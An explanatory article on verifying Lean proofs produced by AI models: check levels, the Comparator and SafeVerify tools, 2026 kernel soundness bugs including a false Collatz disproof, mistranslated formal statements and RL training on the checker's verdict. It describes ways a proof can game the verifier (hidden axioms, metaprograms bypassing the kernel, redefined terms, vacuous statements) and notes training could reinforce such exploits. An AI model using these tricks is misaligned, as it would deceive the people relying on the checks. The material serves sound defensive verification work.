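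- *Choice* provides an element of any type that has at least one, without specifying which.

Authors can declare more axioms, and Lean doesn't stop them from declaring the very theorem they were supposed to prove.

In Lean, the word `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. It lets people outline an argument first and fill in the details later. Internally, it uses an axiom that can prove anything, but a program can detect when a proof relies on that axiom.

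Another extra axiom appears when a proof uses *native evaluation*, which runs a calculation as compiled code because the kernel would be too slow. The kernel then accepts the result without repeating the calculation, so the proof is only as reliable as the compiler.

### Three levels of checking

"Lean accepted the proof" can refer to checks of very different strength. The Lean Language Reference chapter *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest authors, who at worst make mistakes, from malicious ones, who try to get around the system. It places unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category.

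The weakest check is whether the file compiles. If the author is honest, compiling means that the kernel has accepted a proof of the statement, given everything the file imports. But `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, produces only a warning, so a training program that looks only for errors would reward a proof that uses it. If the placeholder is in an earlier lemma, the main theorem may not even show a warning.

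Compiling a proof can also take a lot of computing power. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

A stronger check lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. The list is empty for `swap`, but it would include a hidden `sorry` or an invented axiom. This check is usually enough for a colleague's work, but a Lean file can also contain *metaprograms*, which run while the file compiles. Mathematicians use them to write new tactics. A hostile author could use them to add a theorem without sending it to the kernel, or to change the notation so that a familiar-looking statement means something else. A tool called lean4checker catches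 the first trick by sending the stored proofs through the kernel again, but it can miss the second.

The strongest check runs in a separate process and starts from a trusted copy of the original statement. The Lean Language Reference now recommends this check whenever a proof might be malicious, but in practice people often leave it until later. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, but a Xena post reported in mid-November that many of them had not yet been through all the recommended tests, though it gave no reason to expect failures.

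### Comparator and SafeVerify

The recommended tool for this last check is *Comparator*. The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, built it to judge proofs by language models in the AIMO mathematics competitions. It works with two files. The judge writes a challenge file with the theorem's statement and usually a `sorry` in place of the proof, and the author submits a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. Comparator then takes these steps:

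1. It compiles the challenge in a sandbox, which restricts what the code can do to the rest of the computer.
2. It exports the result to a simple format that another program can read safely.
3. It does the same with the solution.
4. It confirms that the theorem's statement, and every definition the statement uses, are identical in both files.
5. It confirms that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
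6. It sends everything in the solution through the kernel again, and through a second checker if the judge has enabled one.

The fourth step has to cover definitions as well as the statement. Otherwise an author could redefine "prime" to mean "odd" and prove an easy theorem whose text matches the original word for word.

If all the steps succeed, Comparator guarantees that the solution proves the statement in the challenge, uses no forbidden axiom, and passes the kernel. This assumes that the judge trusts everything the challenge file imports and has not already compiled the solution outside the sandbox, where the solution's code could have altered the challenge. It also assumes that the sandbox is secure and the kernel is correct. If the second checker is enabled, only one of the kernel and that checker has to be correct.

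Problems that ask for a value need another check besides the proof check. Suppose a challenge asks the solver to define a number called `answer` and prove that it equals the sum of the first 50 odd numbers. The expected answer is 2,500, but a solver could define `answer` as "the sum of the first 50 odd numbers" and prove the theorem in one step. *Comparator* would accept this, so its documentation requires another verifier, possibly a person, for every such problem. A trainer who uses these problems still needs something like an answer checker.

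*SafeVerify* makes a similar comparison between two files that Lean has already compiled, a target and a submission. It rechecks the contents of both with the kernel, then checks that every theorem in the target appears in the submission with the same name and statement. It also checks that completed definitions haven't changed and that the submission uses only the three standard axioms. The maintainers of PutnamBench, a benchmark of university competition problems, have used it to verify some leaderboard entries.

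SafeVerify's protection is narrower. By default it doesn't recheck the files that a submission imports, and it reads compiled files directly. Comparator's developers avoid this because someone could use a deliberately corrupted file to attack the program that loads it.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

All these checks depend on the kernel, and in the summer of 2026 several people showed that it could accept false proofs. The best-known case involved the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

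On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. The official kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) reports that on 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof and from which any other statement follows. The Lean team posted a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report and published a corrected release the same day.

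The kernel had failed to check some parts of a definition when one data type was nested inside another, so a meaningless expression could get through. Nanoda did check those parts, but the version that accepted the disproof was a week old and had an unrelated fault, which Bailey's project had since fixed. The file exploited both faults. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of nanoda's fault.

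The Lean Language Reference's release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warn that the bug remained exploitable even with Comparator, because the flaw was in the kernel that Comparator used for its final check.

An ordinary proof could not have triggered the bug, because Lean's front end, which reads what an author types, checks the arguments that the kernel missed. The false proof needed a metaprogram that sent the definition directly to the kernel. Some users suggested restricting metaprograms. De Moura argues that this would not solve the problem, since a determined attacker could also write the compiled files by hand or alter the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad input from any source.

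### More bugs found with AI

A few days earlier, Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), that bug could be exploited only from inside the same process as the kernel, where an attacker already had simpler attacks available, so it didn't affect Comparator. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with the company's internal models and found more bugs. The table includes the Collatz bug and shows how nanoda handled each bug.

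| Fix released | Fault in Lean | Result with nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Missing check on nested data types (the Collatz file) | An outdated version accepted the false proof |
| 10 August | Six programming mistakes | Caught all six |
| 21 August | Comparisons whose result depended on earlier comparisons | Rejected both false proofs |
| 21 August | Faulty test of whether something is a proposition | Accepted the false proof |
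| 21 August | Memory corruption when a counter overflowed | Not affected |

The Lean Language Reference's release notes for *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) describe only three of the six mistakes as definite soundness bugs. Only one of those three could get past Comparator when Comparator relied on the official kernel alone.

The three faults fixed on 21 August all led to proofs of `False`. The Lean Language Reference's release notes for *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) state that each required deliberately constructed input, so the faults matter when a proof comes from an untrusted source but not when people compile their own ordinary code. A fault outside the kernel can also mislead users. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a fault the company found in Lean's handling of text that made Lean's editor show a nonsensical proof as checked.

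In all these cases people were looking for bugs or had asked an AI to look. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean and followed these events closely, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) having seen no AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without explicit instructions. This is useful evidence about agents writing proofs on request, but it is less reassuring about training, which can reinforce an exploit that the policy first produced by chance.

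### Is a second checker worth having?

The Collatz case prompted a broader objection from Lawrence Paulson, who helped create the proof assistant Isabelle. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he questions the practice of storing complete proof terms so that a second program can check them. The terms take up a lot of memory, and Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. In the Collatz case the second checker failed too, which Paulson compares to towing a spare car everywhere and finding after a breakdown that it doesn't work either.

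De Moura's account, published two days later, supplied the missing examples. Nanoda had caught all six of the mistakes that Selsam had found by then. De Moura points out that the Collatz file relied on a separate bug in each of two programs, and that an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the file.

The fault in the proposition test, reported later in August, weakens this reply, since the same false proof passed both checkers. Separately written programs can share a mistake, just as separate model judges can. The successful rejections may also make nanoda look more reliable than it is. If the bug hunters were mainly trying to fool the official kernel, they had no particular reason to write files that would also pass another checker. An attacker who knew that both would run could look for a fault in each, like those the Collatz file exploited. Even so, a second checker stopped most of the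 known attacks, so Paulson's claim that it adds nothing no longer holds.

Paulson's other argument is stronger. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, and the Collatz bug was in that part of the kernel. Systems such as HOL Light start with far fewer rules. They use those rules to construct data types and recursive functions outside the kernel, where a mistake can't create a contradiction. They also don't need to store proofs, because only the kernel's rules can create an object that counts as a theorem. Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness, but acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

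A stored proof is still useful for training, because the trainer can run a model's code in isolation, export the proof, and check it elsewhere with several programs. This should take little memory for proofs of competition problems, but memory is a problem for the largest projects. By October one Lean project had more than 50 million lines, and de Moura acknowledged that the current method of external checking doesn't scale to projects of that size.

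### Verified kernels

A more direct response to kernel bugs is to prove that a kernel has none. Mario Carneiro has been working on such a proof for several years with lean4lean, a checker written in Lean. The proof was unfinished in July 2026 and didn't yet cover the part with the Collatz bug, which lean4lean had copied from the official kernel.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Lean began to include in October. It is the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a finished proof of consistency. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. "Consistent" here means that everything con-leche accepts has a *model* in set theory. Roughly, the proof assigns a set to each type and an element of that set to each object of the type. Since `False` corresponds to the empty set, an accepted proof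 of `False` would have to correspond to an element of the empty set, which has no elements.

This rules out programming mistakes like those of the summer without making the check slower. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, and it executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so the assurance is partly circular. But a false proof could pass only by triggering a bug in that kernel, and the known bugs were hard to trigger by accident.

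Breitner recalls that mathematicians soon used con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge published in November.

### What still has to be trusted

A proof about con-leche's source code doesn't cover the compiler that turns the code into a running program, or the *runtime*, the supporting software that manages memory and large numbers. One of the August bugs was in the runtime's memory management, and Lean's developers also replaced an old version of an arithmetic library because it could give wrong results in rare cases.

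Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler and runtime, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A false proof would now have to exploit faults in both compilers or runtimes to pass both programs. Lean's new `lake check --paranoid` command runs these two checkers along with nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel. All five still depend on the operating system and hardware, although someone worried about a faulty machine can repeat the check on another.

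The axioms are a different kind of assumption. Lean's logic is known to be consistent exactly when standard set theory (ZFC) remains consistent when you add the assumption that there are infinitely many *inaccessible cardinals*, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) builds on this result to show that Lean proves exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers as that extended set theory. An inconsistency in the axioms would therefore be a crisis for set theory as well as for Lean, and is a remote concern for anyone training a model.

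A wrong formal statement in the judge's file is a much more ordinary risk, and neither Comparator nor any kernel can detect it.

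## Translating problems into formal statements

A person or a model first has to write each problem in Lean, and a mistake in that translation affects every attempt at the problem. Training can then reward a proof of the wrong statement, even if Lean's kernel has no bugs.

### A false statement and a vacuous one

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In a November 2026 post on Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a Lean definition that looks like this theorem. An equivalent version is:

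```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

In Lean, ℕ is the type of natural numbers, which include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0, so the statement is false. The definition still compiles, because Lean checks only that the statement makes sense, but a sound kernel will reject every proof of it. In training, every attempt at a proof gets a reward of 0, and the policy learns nothing from them. Requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0 would fix the statement.

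The wrong number type can also make a theorem far too easy. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that n³ ≤ n for every negative integer n, and the translator again uses ℕ:

```
theorem cube_le (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : n ^ 3 ≤ n :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

No natural number is less than 0, so the hypothesis h is impossible. The proof only cites a library theorem that contradicts h. It doesn't involve cubes, and it would still pass if the conclusion were n = 7. Such a theorem is *vacuous*, and the policy gets a reward for it without solving the problem.

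A few vacuous statements can supply most of the rewards in a set of hard problems. If 5% of the statements are vacuous and the policy proves them 90% of the time but the others only 2% of the time, about 70% of the accepted proofs are of vacuous statements. GRPO limits the damage because a group of solutions that all pass has no effect on the policy. Expert iteration has no such limit unless the trainer removes proofs of vacuous statements or caps the number of proofs kept per problem.

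Other mistranslations are harmless in training. If a translator turns "n² + n is always even" into "n² − n is always even", the new statement is also true and about as hard to prove. A policy that is only learning to write formal proofs can train on it just as well. This helps explain how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof could learn from a machine-translated training set.

### An audit of five benchmarks

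Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on five widely used collections of formal problems: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Several of these have more than one version, and the 13 versions they checked contain 10,318 statements. The checks produced 4,833 findings, including 398 with a mechanical proof that something was wrong.

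Neither number is an error rate, because the same problem can appear in several versions. Most findings are only warnings, for example about a division where the program couldn't confirm that the divisor isn't 0. When a language model reviewed the ProverBench findings, it dismissed 35% of them as false alarms. Half of the 398 proven faults were ProverBench entries that declared an axiom, which a solver could cite instead of proving anything. The axiom check described earlier would reject such a proof. These checks also miss many errors, because they can't tell whether a statement matches the original problem.

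Many of the warnings arise because Lean gives every operation a value, even where mathematics leaves it undefined. In Lean, 2/0 is 0, the real square root of −1 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers. A formula can therefore change meaning without causing an error message.

The audit also found faults of other kinds:

| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missing part | The problem asks for an inequality and the cases of equality, but the Lean version has only the inequality | Easier to prove |
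| Contradictory hypotheses | A sequence must have no period shorter than N, but the definition counts 0 as a period | Anything follows |
| Error in the original problem | A formula for the solutions of an equation has two variables swapped | Impossible to prove |
| Undefined variable | The problem sets u = y − 2x, but the Lean version lets u be any integer | Impossible to prove |

Deciding what counts as a fault in a formal statement can be difficult. Ammanamanchi and colleagues object that ProofNet's Lean version of a linear algebra exercise omits the condition that a space is finite-dimensional, which they consider essential. But the result also holds in infinite dimensions if one assumes the axiom of choice, as Lean's library does, so the Lean statement is still true and is more general than the exercise.

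Formal statements that are impossible to prove can lower a model's score, while statements that are too weak can raise it. In one test, two models solved none of 20 statements with proven faults that made them impossible to prove. After the statements were corrected, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. With weak statements, the effect was reversed, and the models tested scored lower on a human-corrected version of ProofNet than on the original.

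### Generating and checking a translation

*Autoformalisation* is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a proof checker's language. A model writes one or more candidate statements of the problem in Lean, usually with `sorry` in place of the proof. Developers then use several checks to decide which candidates to keep.

The compiler catches syntax errors and mismatched types, and the model can use its messages to repair the code. But one Lean option treats an undeclared name as a new variable, so a statement with a mistyped variable can compile even though the typo has made it trivial or impossible. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning this option off.

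If a trusted Lean version of a problem already exists, a program can check a new translation against it by trying to derive each statement from the other. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) lists BEq+ as a metric that compares a translation with a trusted version. The program must use only simple derivations, because any two provable statements imply each other. Without that limit, 2 + 2 = 4 would count as equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. New training problems usually have no trusted version, but the same test can show whether several translations agree with each other.

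In back-translation, one model translates the Lean statement into English, and another compares the result with the original problem. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a system in which the first model receives the Lean code without its comments, so that it can't copy the intended meaning from them.

**Direct judging.** A model can also compare the Lean statement with the original problem. This is quick, but the judge can have the same weaknesses as other learned verifiers. *MathForm* (2026) uses the same judging prompt to select training data, to reward the translating model and to evaluate it. If the translating model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, an evaluation with that prompt may not reveal it.

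One way to check a translation is to try to prove the negation of the formal statement. If the negation can be proved, the translation or the original problem is wrong. The counterexample with zeros, for instance, disproves the misstated Fermat theorem. A surprisingly easy proof can also be a sign of a bad translation. When Harmonic's AI system Aristotle solved Erdős Problem 124, the proof was trivial, which showed that the Lean statement was weaker than the problem Paul Erdős had intended. The audit prompt in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) therefore suggests looking for simple proofs and disproofs. On a hard problem, failing to find either is weak evidence that the translation is right.

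This test can't refute a vacuous statement, because no counterexample can satisfy its contradictory hypotheses. A separate check must look for the contradiction. Mei and Douglas take a finished proof, replace the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder, and see whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never used the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other.

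*The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) describes a more aggressive search for contradictions. The Lean code initially assumed results from the literature, and mistranslating one could have made the assumptions inconsistent. A GPT-6 Astra agent spent several hours trying to refute one of these results or prove a stronger theorem than the researchers thought possible. The researchers also replaced the assumed results one by one with formal proofs.

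### How often wrong translations pass

Mei and Douglas tested their checks on three collections of statements that people had labelled correct or incorrect. FLMF covers formulas for special functions and includes some deliberately altered statements. Beyond Compilation has graduate-level problems, and ProofNet has undergraduate ones. The first percentage in each cell is the share of accepted translations that were wrong, and the second is the share of correct translations that the method rejected.

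| Method | FLMF | Beyond Compilation | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 31.0% / 12.1% | 9.2% / 3.3% | 21.4% / 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 15.7% / 17.6% | 4.4% / 11.4% | 14.8% / 8.0% |
| All of Mei and Douglas's checks | 4.8% / 45.1% | 1.9% / 38.4% | 9.2% / 14.7% |

The first percentages depend on how many wrong translations each collection contains. Most of the translations in FLMF are wrong, so with a more accurate translator, a smaller share of the statements that pass the same checks would be wrong. The labels are also imperfect. Only three of the statements accepted from Beyond Compilation were labelled "incorrect", and the experts would have relabelled two of them as correct.

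Combining the checks lowers J on FLMF from 0.73 for GPT-5.5 alone to 0.53, because the combination rejects many correct translations. But J is the wrong measure here, because a rejected translation is only left out of the training set, whereas rejecting a correct solution during training pushes the policy away from it. The main danger of strict filtering is that it may remove some kinds of problem more often than others.

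Model judges aren't enough to catch translation errors, as a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a special function, shows. The source lists the zeros in order of absolute value, but the translation required their real parts to increase along the list. Some zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so no complete list can satisfy this condition, and the theorem was vacuous. All the model judges accepted it and a proof compiled, so only the placeholder check caught the mistake.

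The other was a faithful translation of a false problem about complex functions. The problem claimed that a certain bound holds for every z with a single constant C. For the exponential function, one case of the bound becomes |z| ≤ C|z|², which fails when z is close enough to 0, whatever C is. A program that evaluates formulas at sample points found the counterexample, while every other method in the comparison accepted the statement. This numerical check works only for statements that a program can evaluate, and it can miss errors such as a domain that is too narrow.

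The checks also flagged pairs in RLM25, a collection of 617 pairs of prose and Lean statements from six research-level projects. Experts reviewed the flagged pairs and confirmed defects in 205, a third of the collection. Of these defects, 184 were in the translations and 21 in the sources.

Large translation projects can fail badly even when they check that meaning is preserved. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) recounts that in spring 2026 Meta announced a translation of 26 mathematics textbooks, with 45,000 verified Lean declarations. In its paper, Meta reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalised. A reader, Jack McCarthy, looked for an accurate formalisation in that book and found none. The project had relied mainly on AI models to check that the translations preserved meaning.

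Mathematicians who supervise the translation of their own papers report better results. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), the mathematician Mitchell Taylor recalls that translating a paper was still difficult in February 2026 and that the code was very poor. By November, more than a dozen people in Taylor's research community had verified papers in Lean. Taylor found that about ten hours of classes were enough to learn to check whether the translations were right. This is a personal account, not a measured error rate, but it describes a workable division of labour in which people check the statements and definitions and Lean checks the proofs. *EconCSLib* (2026) recommends the same division.

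### Buzzard's review of OpenAI's release

When OpenAI released its mathematics papers in October 2026, it provided Lean code for 290 theorems. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Some of the code covers only intermediate results, and it seems to Buzzard that OpenAI published before finishing some of the formalisations.

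One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls this corollary an impressive result in itself, but a correct proof of it doesn't verify the claimed proof of the conjecture.

Buzzard's post proposes four questions for any Lean project, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes in full:

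1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Tools such as Comparator and independent kernels can do most of the work on the last three. The first needs someone who understands both the mathematics and the Lean code. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

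### When the statement needs thousands of lines

An expert can check the two-line Fermat statement at a glance, but a short statement may depend on long definitions. One Lean project needed more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib to state the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry, because Mathlib didn't yet define some of the objects in the conjecture.

In 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the essential definitions. They include definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases that belong to no infinite family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

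Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition had produced the wrong group, the list would probably be missing a group, and the theorem would be false. But a proof can't reveal an error that makes the theorem easier. If the definition of "simple" left out some simple groups, for example, the theorem would have fewer cases to cover and might still be provable.

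Comparator doesn't solve this problem, because it takes the definitions in the judge's file as correct. A wrong definition in a shared library would affect every later statement that uses it. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that doing it badly is likely to cause lasting damage.

### Does a formal proof vouch for the prose proof?

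A prose proof can be wrong even when the Lean version states the theorem correctly and proves it. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a prose proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The prose proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof.

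This happens because the model revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process requires the code to follow the original argument. If the argument contains an error, the model can get its code accepted only by departing from the argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. One lemma in the prose paper bounds a function using four additional derivatives, while the closest Lean result uses five and is therefore weaker. Another estimate differs in both its formula and its proof. The Lean code proves the theorem by a different argument that doesn't need the stronger lemma. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the code shows the theorem to be correct, but conclude that it doesn't establish that the prose proof is correct. They don't claim that the prose proof is wrong.

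Even if the Lean proof were translated back into English, someone would still have to confirm that the translation matches both the Lean code and the original argument.

They also argue that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a textbook defines a number as the smallest n for which a certain equation has no solutions, then states a simple identity about it. If the equation has a solution for every n, the number doesn't exist and the identity is meaningless. But Lean's library function for the smallest element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a translation that uses it still compiles and the identity is easy to prove. For some families of equations, no algorithm can always decide whether such a number exists, even if it could solve the halting problem, which no program can solve.

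This result rules out a translator that handles every possible text correctly. It doesn't determine how often a translator will fail on ordinary competition problems, and one could be built to decline doubtful cases.

In training, a mismatch between a prose proof and its formal translation matters only when the policy is rewarded for the prose. If the policy writes its proof directly in Lean, the kernel checks that same proof. But if the policy writes in prose and another model translates the proof into Lean, the translator could repair an error, such as a wrong factorisation, and the policy would get the full reward for an invalid proof.

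Translating final answers can also introduce errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

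## Training on the proof checker's verdict

Once a theorem has a faithful formal statement, Lean can check any number of attempted proofs without an answer key or a model as judge. This almost eliminates false positives. But a model with little practice in Lean rarely writes a proof that passes, so it gets almost no reward to learn from.

### Whole proofs and single tactics

In whole-proof training, the policy writes a complete proof of the formal statement, and Lean's verdict on it is the reward. Xin, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained a prover this way in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*.

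The alternative is to build the proof one tactic at a time. After each tactic, Lean returns the goals that remain. The policy generates several possible next tactics, Lean runs them and rejects any that cause an error, and a search program selects which of the resulting proof states to explore. When no goals remain, the proof is complete, and training can reinforce the tactics that led there.

The search resembles a game such as chess, except that a tactic can split one goal into several, as `constructor` split q ∧ p into q and p in the theorem `swap`. The search needs only one tactic that works for each goal, but it has to prove every goal that the tactic creates.

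Lean's feedback on a single tactic shows whether it is legal, but not whether it helps. For example, rewriting x + y as y + x and then changing it back are both legal steps, but together they make no progress. A search therefore needs an estimate of which positions are promising, and this has to be learned from proof attempts that eventually succeeded or failed.

### Why a beginner earns almost nothing

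In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the Lean statements of 60 olympiad-style problems and let it attempt 128 complete proofs of each without help. It proved six of the 30 basic problems and one of the 30 advanced ones. In GRPO training, the model would learn nothing from the other 53 problems, because the checker would accept none of its proofs.

Much of the difficulty is in writing Lean. When Kung and colleagues also gave the model a correct prose proof, it still solved only 20% of the basic problems and 3.3% of the advanced ones, the same as without it.

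Dedicated provers face the same shortage on harder problems. *Ax-Prover* (Del Tredici, McCarran and colleagues, 2025) describes NuminaMath-LEAN, a collection of about 104,000 formal competition problems from the team behind Kimina-Prover. During reinforcement learning, Kimina-Prover proved about 25% of them, with an average of 68 attempts per problem. People proved another 11%, and the remaining 64% have no proof.

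### Getting more reward from the same checker

The simplest remedy is to choose problems that the policy can sometimes solve. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) translated competition problems into Lean and kept those that the policy proved in one to four of eight attempts. Training then used 24 attempts per problem. At a success rate of one in eight, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 24 attempts produces an accepted proof. But the filter left only 3,800 problems for one starting model and 1,700 for another.

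Splitting a hard problem into subgoals can make it usable for training. Suppose a proof needs three lemmas, and the policy proves each one 10% of the time. If its successes are independent, it proves all three in 0.1% of attempts, so a group of eight whole-proof attempts has a 0.8% chance of containing a success. If the trainer poses each lemma as a separate theorem, a group of eight attempts at any one lemma has a 57% chance of containing a success. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, for example, was trained to break theorems into subgoals.

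However, someone has to choose the lemmas, and a badly chosen lemma can be false or as hard to prove as the original theorem. Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from the proposed lemmas before anyone has proved them, but it can't determine whether they make the problem easier.

Letting the policy try to prove a statement's negation helps when the statement is false, as many machine-translated statements are. A correct disproof then earns a reward and gives the policy practice. Disproving is also useful outside training. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) let general models submit either a proof or a disproof, and the models found short disproofs of several misstated conjectures, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a necessary hypothesis.

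In Ji and colleagues' system, the policy uses Lean's error messages to revise its failed proofs. The reward still depends on whether the code compiles, with a smaller reward for using the required format. To prepare the policy, the team first trained it on failed proofs paired with corrections by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that Lean had accepted. The training excludes the text of Lean's messages from the loss, so the policy learns to respond to errors rather than predict them.

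*Compile to Compress* (2026) points out that long error messages in the checker's feedback fill the model's context and increase the compute needed for each attempt.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined several of these methods. The company first fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million prose problems into Lean, according to its *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that this produced 80 million formal problems, or about 80 for each original.

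AlphaProof then learned by a version of AlphaZero, the algorithm that DeepMind had used for chess and Go:

1. A language model suggests tactics for the current goal.
2. A tree search tries to build a proof or a disproof from them, with Lean checking the steps.
3. Each verified proof or disproof reinforces the language model.
4. The improved model goes on to harder problems.

According to Lemmata's blog post *alphaproof and the imo*, AlphaZero uses a neural network to predict how successful each next move will be. This lets the search spend most of its time on promising moves. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* reports that AlphaProof needed fewer search steps for the same problems as training progressed.

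For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained during the contest. It generated variations of one problem and trained only on that problem and its variants until it found a full proof. On the Lean forum, Rute (2024) relays examples from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, in which AlphaProof might first try a statement for even numbers, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some limit.

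The variants supply rewards when the original problem supplies none. If a policy proves a statement for even numbers, training reinforces tactics that may also work in the general case. This is test-time reinforcement learning, like the majority-vote method described earlier, but with Lean as the verifier. A variant that is trivial or unrelated to the original problem can waste effort.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point below gold. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants had two sessions of 4.5 hours.

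Some of the problems asked for an answer, such as all functions with a certain property, as well as a proof. A reader in the online thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025) quotes the research paper as explaining that Gemini 1.5 Pro used Python to generate hundreds of candidate answers for AlphaProof to work with. The candidates included the correct answer to every such problem. Nearly all the candidates are wrong, so the ability to disprove statements is valuable here.

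The contest result is now mainly of historical interest, because in Moalla and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol proved all six problems of the 2026 olympiad in Lean for about $8 each.

### What reinforcement learning added to whole-proof models

Whole-proof systems are easier to train than a tree search, but much of their ability comes from the model they start with and the proofs it imitates. The table shows how much accuracy on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal competition problems, rose after further training. The figures for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 and STP-Lean come from *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026).

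| Starting model | Attempts per test problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 32 | 46.2% | 48.0% |
| STP-Lean | 64 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| Kimina-Prover, 7B version | 128 | 67.2% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B version | 128 | 76.2% | 78.2% |

The last two rows show the Leanabell models. Reinforcement learning may not account for their whole gain, because they were first trained on Claude's corrections and can use Lean's error messages to revise each proof during the test. Even so, the version based on Kimina-Prover did about as well with 128 attempts as Kimina-Prover itself did with 1,024.

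Small gains are unsurprising when a model is already a trained prover and the new training set has only a few thousand problems. The original Kimina and DeepSeek teams ran reinforcement learning on much larger models, with 72 billion and 671 billion parameters. Ji and colleagues argue that the models had to be this large because training rarely allows more than 8 to 32 attempts per problem, and a weak model seldom succeeds in that many attempts.

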